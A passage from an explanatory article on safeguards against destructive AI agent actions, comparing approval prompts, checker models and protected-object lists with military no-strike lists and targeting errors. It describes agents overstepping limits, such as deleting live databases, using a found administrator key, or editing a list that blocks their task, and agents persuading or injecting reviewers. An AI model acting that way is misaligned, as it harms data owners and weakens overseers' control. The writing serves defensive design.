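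Asking the agent for an explanation would probably not have prevented this. A truthful agent with the same misunderstanding would have said it was comparing two structures using a disposable database. The name "migrate diff" also suggests a harmless comparison. A second model that read the command and the explanation could easily have agreed.

A better checker would connect to the address and look at the data. A disposable database should be empty or contain only test data, while this one had real users and reviews. A short program could do the check without AI. It could count the rows at the address and stop if it found any, or compare the address with the one the public website uses.

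The checker needs its own connection to the database, preferably a read-only one. If it relies on a summary prepared by the agent, the check is primed again. It should also query the database immediately before the action. Even a live query can't establish what the developer wants. The rows might belong to an abandoned experiment that the developer would be happy to lose, so when the program finds rows, it should ask the developer rather than simply forbid the command.

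### Why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer

The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode is a classifier, a model that labels each action "allow" or "block." Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's messages and the tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. An honest agent could also mislead the reviewer. If it mistakenly believes a shared database is its own, its explanation will be sincere and persuasive.

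Tool results pose a different danger because they include web pages and files that outsiders may have written. An attacker can hide instructions in them, which is called prompt injection. A reviewer that never reads the tool results can't be directly influenced by them. A separate program scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds something that looks like an attack.

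In Anthropic's other tests, the reviewer missed more dangerous actions when it received the agent's messages and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The reviewer therefore needs the user's messages to determine what the agent may do.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported results for the reviewer, which then ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer's first stage is a fast filter that examines each action and leans toward blocking. In the second stage, the model reasons more carefully about anything the filter flagged.

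| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real "overeager" ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data to outsiders missed, from 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized.

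Adding a second stage increased the misses because the reviewer blocks an action only if both stages object, so the second stage can remove a block but never add one. In the earlier calculation, an objection from either checker was enough. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of errors and both have to object, the pair misses 19%, compared with 10% for one checker alone. Requiring both to object reduces false alarms but increases misses, which may be a good tradeoff for routine coding but is a bad one for deleting a customer database.

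The 17% figure is about nine actions out of 52, so from chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterward. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a reviewer may also find harder to catch.

A reviewer that doesn't see the agent's explanations reasons more independently, but hiding the tool results also leaves it with less data. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding the results protects against prompt injection. In the July case, such a reviewer would have seen the database's address but nothing showing that it held real users' data.

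A developer could probably get most of both benefits by having a fixed program query the live system and pass only numbers and dates to the reviewer, because it is hard to hide an instruction to a language model in values like a row count.

Anthropic also says its reviewer, which checks actions, complements monitoring that reads the agent's reasoning. Reading the reasoning may reveal a harmful plan whose individual steps look innocent, and reviewing actions may catch a harmful step even if the agent conceals its reasons. Because the two checks use different evidence, we have less reason to expect them to fail together.

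### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A checker that runs on the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, may have the same blind spots. Studies of correlated errors suggest that using a model from another company helps less than one might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On the second, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

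Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but only by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger one. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company had built them. The most accurate checkers may therefore also be the most likely to repeat a strong agent's mistakes.

The same study tested models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In several cases, the judge overrated models from its own company even more. A reviewer of agent actions might similarly accept a command because it would have written the same one.

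The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model fails when the other does, and it isn't the shared fraction in the calculation at the start of this section. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also counts cases where only one model is wrong. Each model answers a question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers for any two models. The measure is the number of pairings in which both give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. If one model gives the same wrong answer three times out of five and the other gives it twice, with all their other answers correct, the result is 6 out of 19, or 32%.

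AI models from competing companies also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall exactly together. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

If three forecasters are equally accurate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of one forecaster's error variance (a measure of how far the forecasts tend to miss):

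*remaining share = (1 + 2r) / 3*

Averaging three forecasts with unrelated errors leaves a third of the error variance of a single forecast. With a correlation of 0.2, as among people, 47% remains, and with the models' correlation of 0.77, 85% remains. Consulting all three models is therefore only slightly better than consulting one. The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. Part of the correlation may also be harmless, since sensible forecasters will all be wrong when something unlikely happens.

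None of these experiments had a model review another model's tool calls, and most of the models are now old. Reviewing is also a different task from acting, so a second copy of the agent's own model might catch an error because it was told to check whether a database could be live, which the agent never considered while working. But a rival company's model that reads the same wrong label will probably make the same mistake. A company with a limited budget will likely gain more from letting the checker inspect the system independently than from using another company's model.

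### Teams of agents

When several agents work together, each can act as if checking were someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models.

In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to decide which to favor.

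The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, but only one to five points with the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team.

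Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, or to try to fix the harm when they found it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. The explanation was much weaker for the news task. A Claude model identified the behaviors in the transcripts, so it may have missed some of the same things the agents did.

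Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. Group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. On the news task, this closed the gap only partly for one model.

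These experiments measured how agents balanced safety against cost, not how well they caught mistaken deletions. But the finding about reviewers is relevant, because the calculation at the start of this section assumes that people or models check just as carefully when they know someone else is checking too. If two independent checkers each relax and miss 30% of errors instead of 10%, together they miss 9%, barely fewer than one careful checker. If they also rely on the same source for half of the errors, they miss 19.5%, nearly twice as many as one careful checker.

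Two approvers should therefore have different jobs, so that neither can assume the other has already done theirs. For a payment, one could confirm the supplier's bank details by phone while the other checks that the goods arrived.

### Changes to Maven after Minab

Palantir and the military changed Maven in dozens of ways after the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

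Public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it is independent of the military's own databases. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps. The Minab school had been visible online for years, so even a crude comparison might have raised doubts about the target. But an enemy could put a false label on a public map to protect a weapons store, which is a good reason to send mismatches to an analyst instead of dropping the target automatically.

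The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this kind could already flag old data and prompt further checks, so using outdated images would have been a preventable failure to configure the software. That may be part of the explanation. But commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, and a better warning won't help if they can bypass it too. The new checks give reviewers better data but do not give anyone new authority to stop a strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own.

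Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases. If it flags a school that a database labels as a barracks, the label stays wrong until someone corrects the database. Staff who use the database through other software won't see the flag and may repeat the mistake. The 2019 note about the school failed for much the same reason.

Each flag therefore needs to reach a person who can correct the database, and the target should stay on hold until that person answers. An AI agent's checker needs a similar arrangement. If the checker blocks a deletion because a list of resources is out of date, but nobody corrects the list, the next agent will start from the same error.

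## How can some objects be put off limits?

An approver and a second checker both have to judge each action as it comes up. Armed forces avoid some of these judgments by deciding in advance which places they will not attack and recording them on a no-strike list. A protected-object list can do the same for an AI agent.

### How US forces build a no-strike list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff described the process in their 2015 instruction, which a 2024 edition has replaced, so some details may have changed. Each regional command keeps a list for its region, preferably with one coordinator in charge. The coordinator first searches MIDB, the military's target database, for the codes of protected types of facility, such as 43410 for hospitals and 77810 for embassies. This search is quick, but it finds only facilities already entered under the right code.

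The instruction divides the facilities into two categories. The more sensitive one includes schools, hospitals, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams that could flood civilian areas. The less sensitive one includes homes, markets, banks and most power stations, and would also cover the bakery next to the invented warehouse.

Other entries come from people who know the area. Military units, intelligence agencies and allied forces can all nominate a site, and the instruction provides for outsiders to phone, email or visit with information. Scantlin (2020), a civil affairs officer in the US Army Reserve, argued that targeting staffs make too little use of what is known by civil affairs teams, who work with local civilians.

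Each entry has at least a country, an identification number, a category code, a name, coordinates and the method used to obtain the coordinates. If the target coordinates in Belgrade had come with a similar note of the method, reviewers could have seen that they were an estimate.

The Defense Intelligence Agency checks entries for errors, such as two names for one place or a number that belongs to a different site. If a site is in danger, the command can list it first and verify it later. This is sensible because people can die if a site is missing from the list, which is worse than the delay a mistaken entry usually causes.

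### Restricted targets and Germany's reservation

A restricted target list contains lawful targets that a force may attack only under stated conditions. For example, a commander may want to keep listening to an enemy radio station, or to leave a bridge standing for use after the war. The US version records each restriction, the reason for it, who requested it and who can approve an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require this list to be kept separate from the no-strike list. If the two were mixed, staff could mistake a hospital for a target they may attack with senior approval.

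Some entries on the no-strike list rest only on policy, so the difference between that list and the restricted list is not simply one of law versus policy. NATO's 2016 doctrine described attacks on listed sites as violations of international law, agreements, NATO policy or the rules of engagement. Germany entered a reservation to make it "crystal clear" that such an attack is not always illegal. For instance, NATO governments might protect a bridge because a neighboring country's trade depends on it, even if the enemy's army also uses it.

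The reason an object is on the list matters when someone wants to remove it. Governments can change their own policy on the bridge, but a commander can't make a working hospital lawful to attack by deleting it from the list. If the list doesn't give reasons, readers may treat both entries as equally negotiable.

### How an object loses its protection

A school can lose its protection if fighters store weapons in it. For hospitals, the First Geneva Convention also requires the attacker to first give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply.

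Under the 2015 instruction, staff add a second database record for the military use and move the building from the no-strike list to a target list before a strike. Normally only the head of the regional command or a designated representative may do this, and the command must record the time and the reason. In NATO, if the member governments or the supreme commander listed the site, removing it requires approval under procedures that the supreme commander sets.

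US forces may strike a site without first changing the list when intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent, or when troops are taking fire from it. Some exception is necessary because soldiers under fire can't wait for a database update. However, the exception removes a check when people are most likely to misidentify a building.

The instruction makes it harder for a site to regain its protection. If a former school shows no sign of becoming a school again within 12 months, the command should have the site's protected record removed from the database, leaving only its military record. Analysts are supposed to keep the removed record under review, but if they forget and the school reopens in the fourteenth month, the database will still list it only as a military target.

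Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) points out that Additional Protocol I defines a military objective by the circumstances at the time of the attack, so a building's legal status does not depend on what a database says. A list entry is only evidence of what the building is, and that evidence gets weaker with age.

### Five ways a list fails

| Failure | Example from a strike | Example with an agent |
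|---|---|---|
| The object is missing | Minab: the school apparently had no protected record of its own | Nobody has listed a new customer database |
| The entry is wrong or old | Belgrade: the embassy's entry had its former address | The entry names a server that the company has replaced |
| The list does not reach whoever is acting | Kunduz: the gunship crew took off without it | A subagent starts work without the main agent's instructions |
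| Nobody recognizes the object as the listed one | Kunduz: headquarters had matching coordinates but did not compare them | The agent reaches a listed database under another name |
| People read absence from the list as permission | Belgrade: reviewers found no protected site at the aim point, and the strike went ahead | The agent deletes a backup because it is not on the list |

These failures need different remedies. More careful data entry would not have helped the crew over Kunduz, because the hospital's entry was already correct. Distributing the list faster would have given everyone the wrong address for the embassy in Belgrade.

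A missing entry does much less harm if people treat unlisted objects as unknown. For example, the Kabul car's absence from a no-strike list was not evidence that it was a legitimate target.

The 2015 instruction requires staff to give each civilian site on a military base its own record and to assume that the site has a protected function unless someone confirms otherwise. If the Minab school had had such a record, comparing the lists could have shown a conflict with the base's target record, which someone would have had to resolve.

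### A protected-object list for an agent

An agent usually has to work with the things it must not destroy. A coding agent may need to read a customer database every day, so a ban on all contact would make it useless. The list should therefore name forbidden actions as well as objects. An entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | The live customer database, with its permanent identifier |
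| Other known names | "customers-live" and "shop-main" |
| Never allowed | Deleting the database, its tables or its backups |
| Allowed under conditions | Changing its structure, with a backup less than an hour old and the owner's approval |
| Reason | Contracts with customers |
| Owner | A named engineer, with a deputy |
| Who may change the entry | The owner and the head of engineering together |
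| Next review | March 1 |

The "never allowed" row works like a no-strike list, and the conditions work like a restricted target list. The reason is included because of the problem Germany raised. A manager can end a holiday freeze on software changes early but can't waive a legal duty to keep tax records.

Anyone in the company should be able to add an object to the list, even before the owner has checked it, but only the people named in the entry should be able to remove it. The agent should not be able to edit the list. Otherwise it could remove an entry that was blocking its task, perhaps because it believed the entry was out of date.

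### Forbidden objects or permitted objects?

The list above names objects that the agent may not alter. A company could instead list the objects that the agent may alter and forbid everything else. The difference matters most for new objects. With a list of forbidden objects, a new database is exposed until someone adds it. The average number of important objects exposed at any time is:

*exposed objects = new objects per week × share that are important × weeks until someone lists them*

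If a company creates 20 databases and storage folders a week, 5% of them are important, and it takes four weeks to add an important one to the list of protected objects, then on average 20 × 0.05 × 4 = 4 important objects are unprotected. If the company instead lists the objects the agent is permitted to alter, none of those four is unprotected. But if the agent needs to alter three of the 20 new objects each week, someone has to approve three additions a week.

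That is a small burden to accept for preventing mistaken deletions, but it would be a large one if the agent also needed permission to read each new file. A company could therefore let the agent read any file except listed secrets, but delete only files it created or those in a few named test folders.

A list of permitted objects fails when an entry is too broad or wrong. In the September 2026 deletion, permission to clear the test area would have been too broad, because it would have covered the junctions that led to the live files. The Minab school was, in effect, a wrong entry on the military's list.

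For planned strikes, armed forces use both kinds of list, so a building must be on a target list and not on the no-strike list. Even then, under NATO's 2016 doctrine, targets on the main list lack final legal clearance until staff select them for attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require commands to compare the lists whenever one of them changes. A program could make the same comparison before each deletion by an agent and block the deletion if the object is on both lists.

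### Instructions, checking models and locks

A protected-object list has no effect until something enforces it. The easiest way to enforce it is to write "never delete the customer database" in the instructions that the agent reads at the start of a session. The instructions can also give the reason for the rule, which may help the agent apply it to cases the author did not foresee. But the agent has to remember the rule, recognize that it applies to the object it is about to change, and follow it. In a long session, the harness may condense earlier messages and drop the rule.

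A separate model that checks the agent's actions does not depend on the agent's memory. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, currently has a reviewer with "hard denies", which are rules against actions it should never approve, even if the user asks. The built-in rule covers sending code or secrets to outsiders. Organizations can add their own, such as a rule against deleting a customer database.

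The reviewer still has to recognize that an action falls under the rule. In one case inside the company, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The reviewer blocked it, but could easily have missed the danger without knowing that the site was public. Tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, suggest that such information helps. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more details about the systems it was protecting, and the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks did not specifically test hard denies, and the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

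A user can also get around a hard deny by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. In August, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Even in auto mode, the user's narrower permission rules take effect before the reviewer sees an action, so a rule that always allows a particular script may let it run without review. Pilots have no comparable setting for turning off a no-strike entry they disagree with.

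The third option is a lock in the target system, so that the database or cloud service blocks the action. Many cloud databases have "deletion protection," a setting that someone must turn off before anyone can delete the database. A company can also give the agent separate credentials that let it read data but not delete it. Backups under another account may make a deletion reversible, but they don't prevent it. At DataTalks.Club, the surviving copy was one the owner had no authority to restore.

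| Protection | What it depends on | What it may not stop |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the agent | The agent remembers the rule, recognizes the object and obeys | An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy |
| A rule in a checking model | Every action goes through the model, which has enough information to recognize the danger | Actions in another mode, or inside a script that the model does not examine |
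| Deletion protection | The agent cannot turn the setting off | Emptying the tables while leaving the database in place |
| Separate credentials | The agent cannot find a more powerful password or key | Harmful changes that the account is allowed to make |
| Backups under another account | The agent cannot reach that account, and someone has tested the backups | The deletion itself, leaks, and the loss of anything newer than the last backup |

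A lock is the best choice for the most important objects because it doesn't depend on a model detecting the danger. But a database can't easily distinguish an agent deleting a customer's record at the customer's request from one deleting it by mistake, so instructions and checking models are better suited to cases that depend on what the user wants.

Locks depend on keeping the agent's account separate from the administrator's. An agent on a developer's laptop may find an administrator's key in an old settings file and use it because the task seems to require it. The agent would then have the administrator's access, even though the company had set up two accounts.

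### The same database under another name

Suppose the protected-object list contains a database called "customers-live." The reporting team uses the name "reports," which normally points to a nightly copy of it. In March the copy fails, and an engineer redirects "reports" to the live database so the weekly figures will be ready on time, then forgets to change it back. In May someone asks an agent to empty the orders table in the reporting copy before reloading it.

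The agent prepares a command to empty the table at "reports." The checker doesn't find "reports" on the list and lets the command through. The network then directs the connection to the live server, and the command deletes the company's real orders, even though everyone used the name correctly as they understood it.

A better checker would look up the name's network address before consulting the list. It would block the command because "reports" and "customers-live" have the same address. But an address can change too, for example when the company moves the database to a new server. It is safer to connect to the database, read its permanent identifier and compare that with the list. The checker should do this on the same connection that will carry the command, because otherwise someone could redirect the name between the check and the deletion.

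This method will produce some false alarms, because an exact copy of a database may have the same identifier as the original. In that case the checker should ask the owner. Deletion protection would not help in this example, because the agent is emptying a table and leaving the database in place. Credentials that can't delete anything in the live database would stop the agent's command, whichever name it used for the database.

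Military lists have the same difficulty. When a protected site is inside a military target, the two may share an identification number, and staff then tell them apart by category code, a suffix and often the name. A program that compared only the numbers would confuse them. The 2015 instruction also covers computer networks, such as a hospital's. People who nominate a network are asked to give its internet address and the physical location of its machines, so that there are two ways to recognize it.

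### Keeping the list accurate

Each entry needs an owner who has to respond when someone questions it. After the Minab strike, Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target once someone has raised a concern. A company could require the owner to answer within two working days and keep the object off limits until then.

Entries also need expiry dates, but a prohibition should not lapse automatically the way a permission does. An agent's permission to delete files in a folder should end if nobody renews it. The protection of a customer database should continue past its expiry date while the owner and the deputy receive reminders, so that the database doesn't lose its protection because its owner was on vacation.

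An expired permission should actually stop working, because people can ignore a warning, as commanders reportedly did with the database alerts before Minab.

A rule requiring recent information can also cover the wrong information. Under the 2015 instruction, images for a collateral damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. According to a footnote, this limit sets no standard for updating intelligence databases, so planners could have recent pictures of the area around a target and a ten-year-old description of the target itself. Crust News reported that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the failure to update the database before Minab "went beyond mere negligence." The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

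An AI company's customers can check their lists much more easily than an army can. A cloud provider can supply a current inventory of databases and storage, so a program could compare it with the list every night. The program would find entries for objects that no longer exist, objects that nobody has listed, and pairs of names that refer to the same object. If someone dealt with the results each morning, and this cut the delay in the earlier example from four weeks to one day, the average number of exposed objects would fall from four to about 0.14.

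Every tool should read the same list at the moment of action. If each team pastes a copy into its own agent's instructions, the copies will soon differ. US forces distribute the no-strike list mainly through a database called MIDB, but send it by email or other means to units without access. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that delays raise the risk of unintended damage. When an agent's harness can't reach the list, it should refuse deletions until the connection returns. One wrong entry in a shared list affects every tool, so the checker should still inspect the live object.

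A list of names can't cover objects that don't exist yet, so it helps to protect categories instead. A rule that protects "every backup" also applies to a backup the company creates tomorrow, much as a search for code 43410 finds every hospital with that code. Someone still has to assign the category. A company could refuse to create a database without a category label, and forbid agents to delete any older object that lacks one.

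An object that becomes important after someone has labeled it is harder to protect. A spreadsheet that began as a test may become the only record of which customers have paid. Its name and location stay the same, so an inventory check would find nothing new. A program could detect that more people have started editing it, but someone who uses the spreadsheet would have to explain why it matters.

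## Do human approvers catch dangerous actions?

Approval gates, second checks and protected-object lists often leave the decision to a person when a rule or checker can't settle whether an agent should be allowed to delete something. When Anthropic tested people in this role in 2026, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command.

### One dangerous command each

For the test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work with an agent in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about the permission prompts.

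People refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions let through, was therefore 86.4% for people and 11% for the reviewer. People also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automatic reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

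The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so the rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The study also used only clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how either side would handle subtle ones.

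Anthropic does not report how often each side blocked harmless actions in the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier test on its own staff's work, the automatic reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so it probably did not reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study while announcing that this reviewer would replace most prompts. Still, the gap is so wide that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

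### What the person adds to the machine

The company also reported how often one side caught a command that the other allowed, which is enough to work out the full overlap:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous actions, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so also asking every person about every command would have prevented six more.

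If human checks had been independent of the model reviewer's, people would have refused the 116 commands it missed at the same rate as any others (13.6%), which would be about 16 commands. They refused six, or about 5%. The commands the model missed were apparently also harder for people to catch, perhaps because they looked more ordinary.

This changes the earlier estimate that a developer's review, coming after an automatic one, pays for itself only when the possible loss is above about $17,000. That estimate assumed the developer catches 90% of the remaining mistakes, and at 5% the threshold rises to about $290,000. A developer who spent a full minute on the request would probably do better than the testers, but an approval prompt can't make anyone spend that long.

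### Approval in ordinary use

Outside the study, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its individual permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. In 25% of interactive sessions, the user starts with permission checks switched off, so there is no approver. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that can do almost anything on a computer.

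If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of all requests, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The rate is worrying mainly because most people in the experiment approved a request they should have refused.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

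### Why people approve without looking

Approving requests without examining them is called rubber-stamping. It is easy to blame on laziness, but several features of the job encourage it.

One reason approvers may miss dangerous requests is that such requests are rare. Psychologists have studied this effect by asking people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Professionals are affected too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

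People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, or because they demand more evidence before calling something a target. The percentages don't carry over to permission prompts, since an approver reads a single request rather than searching a picture. But the same habits would make an approver read only the first few words of a command, or assume there is a good reason for a strange one.

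Repetition makes this worse. Some software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) kept approving requests. The paper warns that they may have done so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that infers what users want from repeated approvals could therefore be wrong.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who starts out perfectly reliable and makes more mistakes with each request. Sending this reviewer more actions made the system safer up to a point, but after that more dangerous actions got through because the reviewer was worn out. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse as they tire, so it is not evidence about real people, but the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study makes the assumption plausible.

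Many approval requests are also hard to understand. Zhong and colleagues found that user review was a factor in 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (a few reports had both problems). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most products show the least information for their most common kind of request, displaying only a raw command on a single line.

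Approving also has no immediate downside for the approver. Refusing delays the work and may start an argument with a colleague who wants it finished. If the approval was a mistake, the harm may appear weeks later and fall on someone else. Changing the incentives may help somewhat. In the visual search experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although a target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward.

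### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

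People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Participants also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is reasonable in general, but it means a good reputation can make people check less.

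Changing an answer is not always a mistake, because the advice may be right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and measured how often they followed wrong AI advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials where it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education. As shares of all trials in those rounds, including those where the advice was right, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%.

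Training might explain the difference, but the cadets also did better at the task in practice, getting 77% correct against the other group's 52%. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and cite the 1988 case in which the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. Teaching approvers to distrust agents could therefore increase false alarms without making approvers better at telling good requests from bad ones.

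Someone approving an agent's actions is probably in a worse position than these participants, because the approver sees the agent's proposal first, while the participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own.

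### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known military case of alleged rubber-stamping comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspects for assassination. According to an excerpt published by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

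According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military says that the system's data is only advisory and that people still make the key targeting decisions. This doesn't settle how careful the reviews were, since a person can make a decision in only 20 seconds. But Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, write that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders had decided to require.

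The 20-second figure is therefore one source's disputed account, not an established average. If some reviews did take 20 seconds, what they checked was a bigger problem than how short they were. The same column reports that about 10% of Lavender's targets were errors, and a check of the person's sex would have found only the women among those wrongly marked. If Kahn and colleagues are right, better reviewers might not have helped much either, because someone who carefully applies a loose standard will still approve many wrong targets.

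### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also remain alert to automation bias, so the law requires more than having a person present.

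The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, and from December 2, 2027, to other high-risk systems. An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside the high-risk categories, and the Act exempts military systems altogether.

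Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse, but most of them didn't use it. That power is the easiest part of such a duty to provide. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do what each decision requires. A company could partly address this by measuring how many dangerous requests its approvers catch.

### Asking fewer questions

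Researchers have tested some remedies for rubber-stamping on human users, and others only in simulations or not at all. The most popular remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that confining an agent to a sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%, but this doesn't show that users examine the remaining prompts any better.

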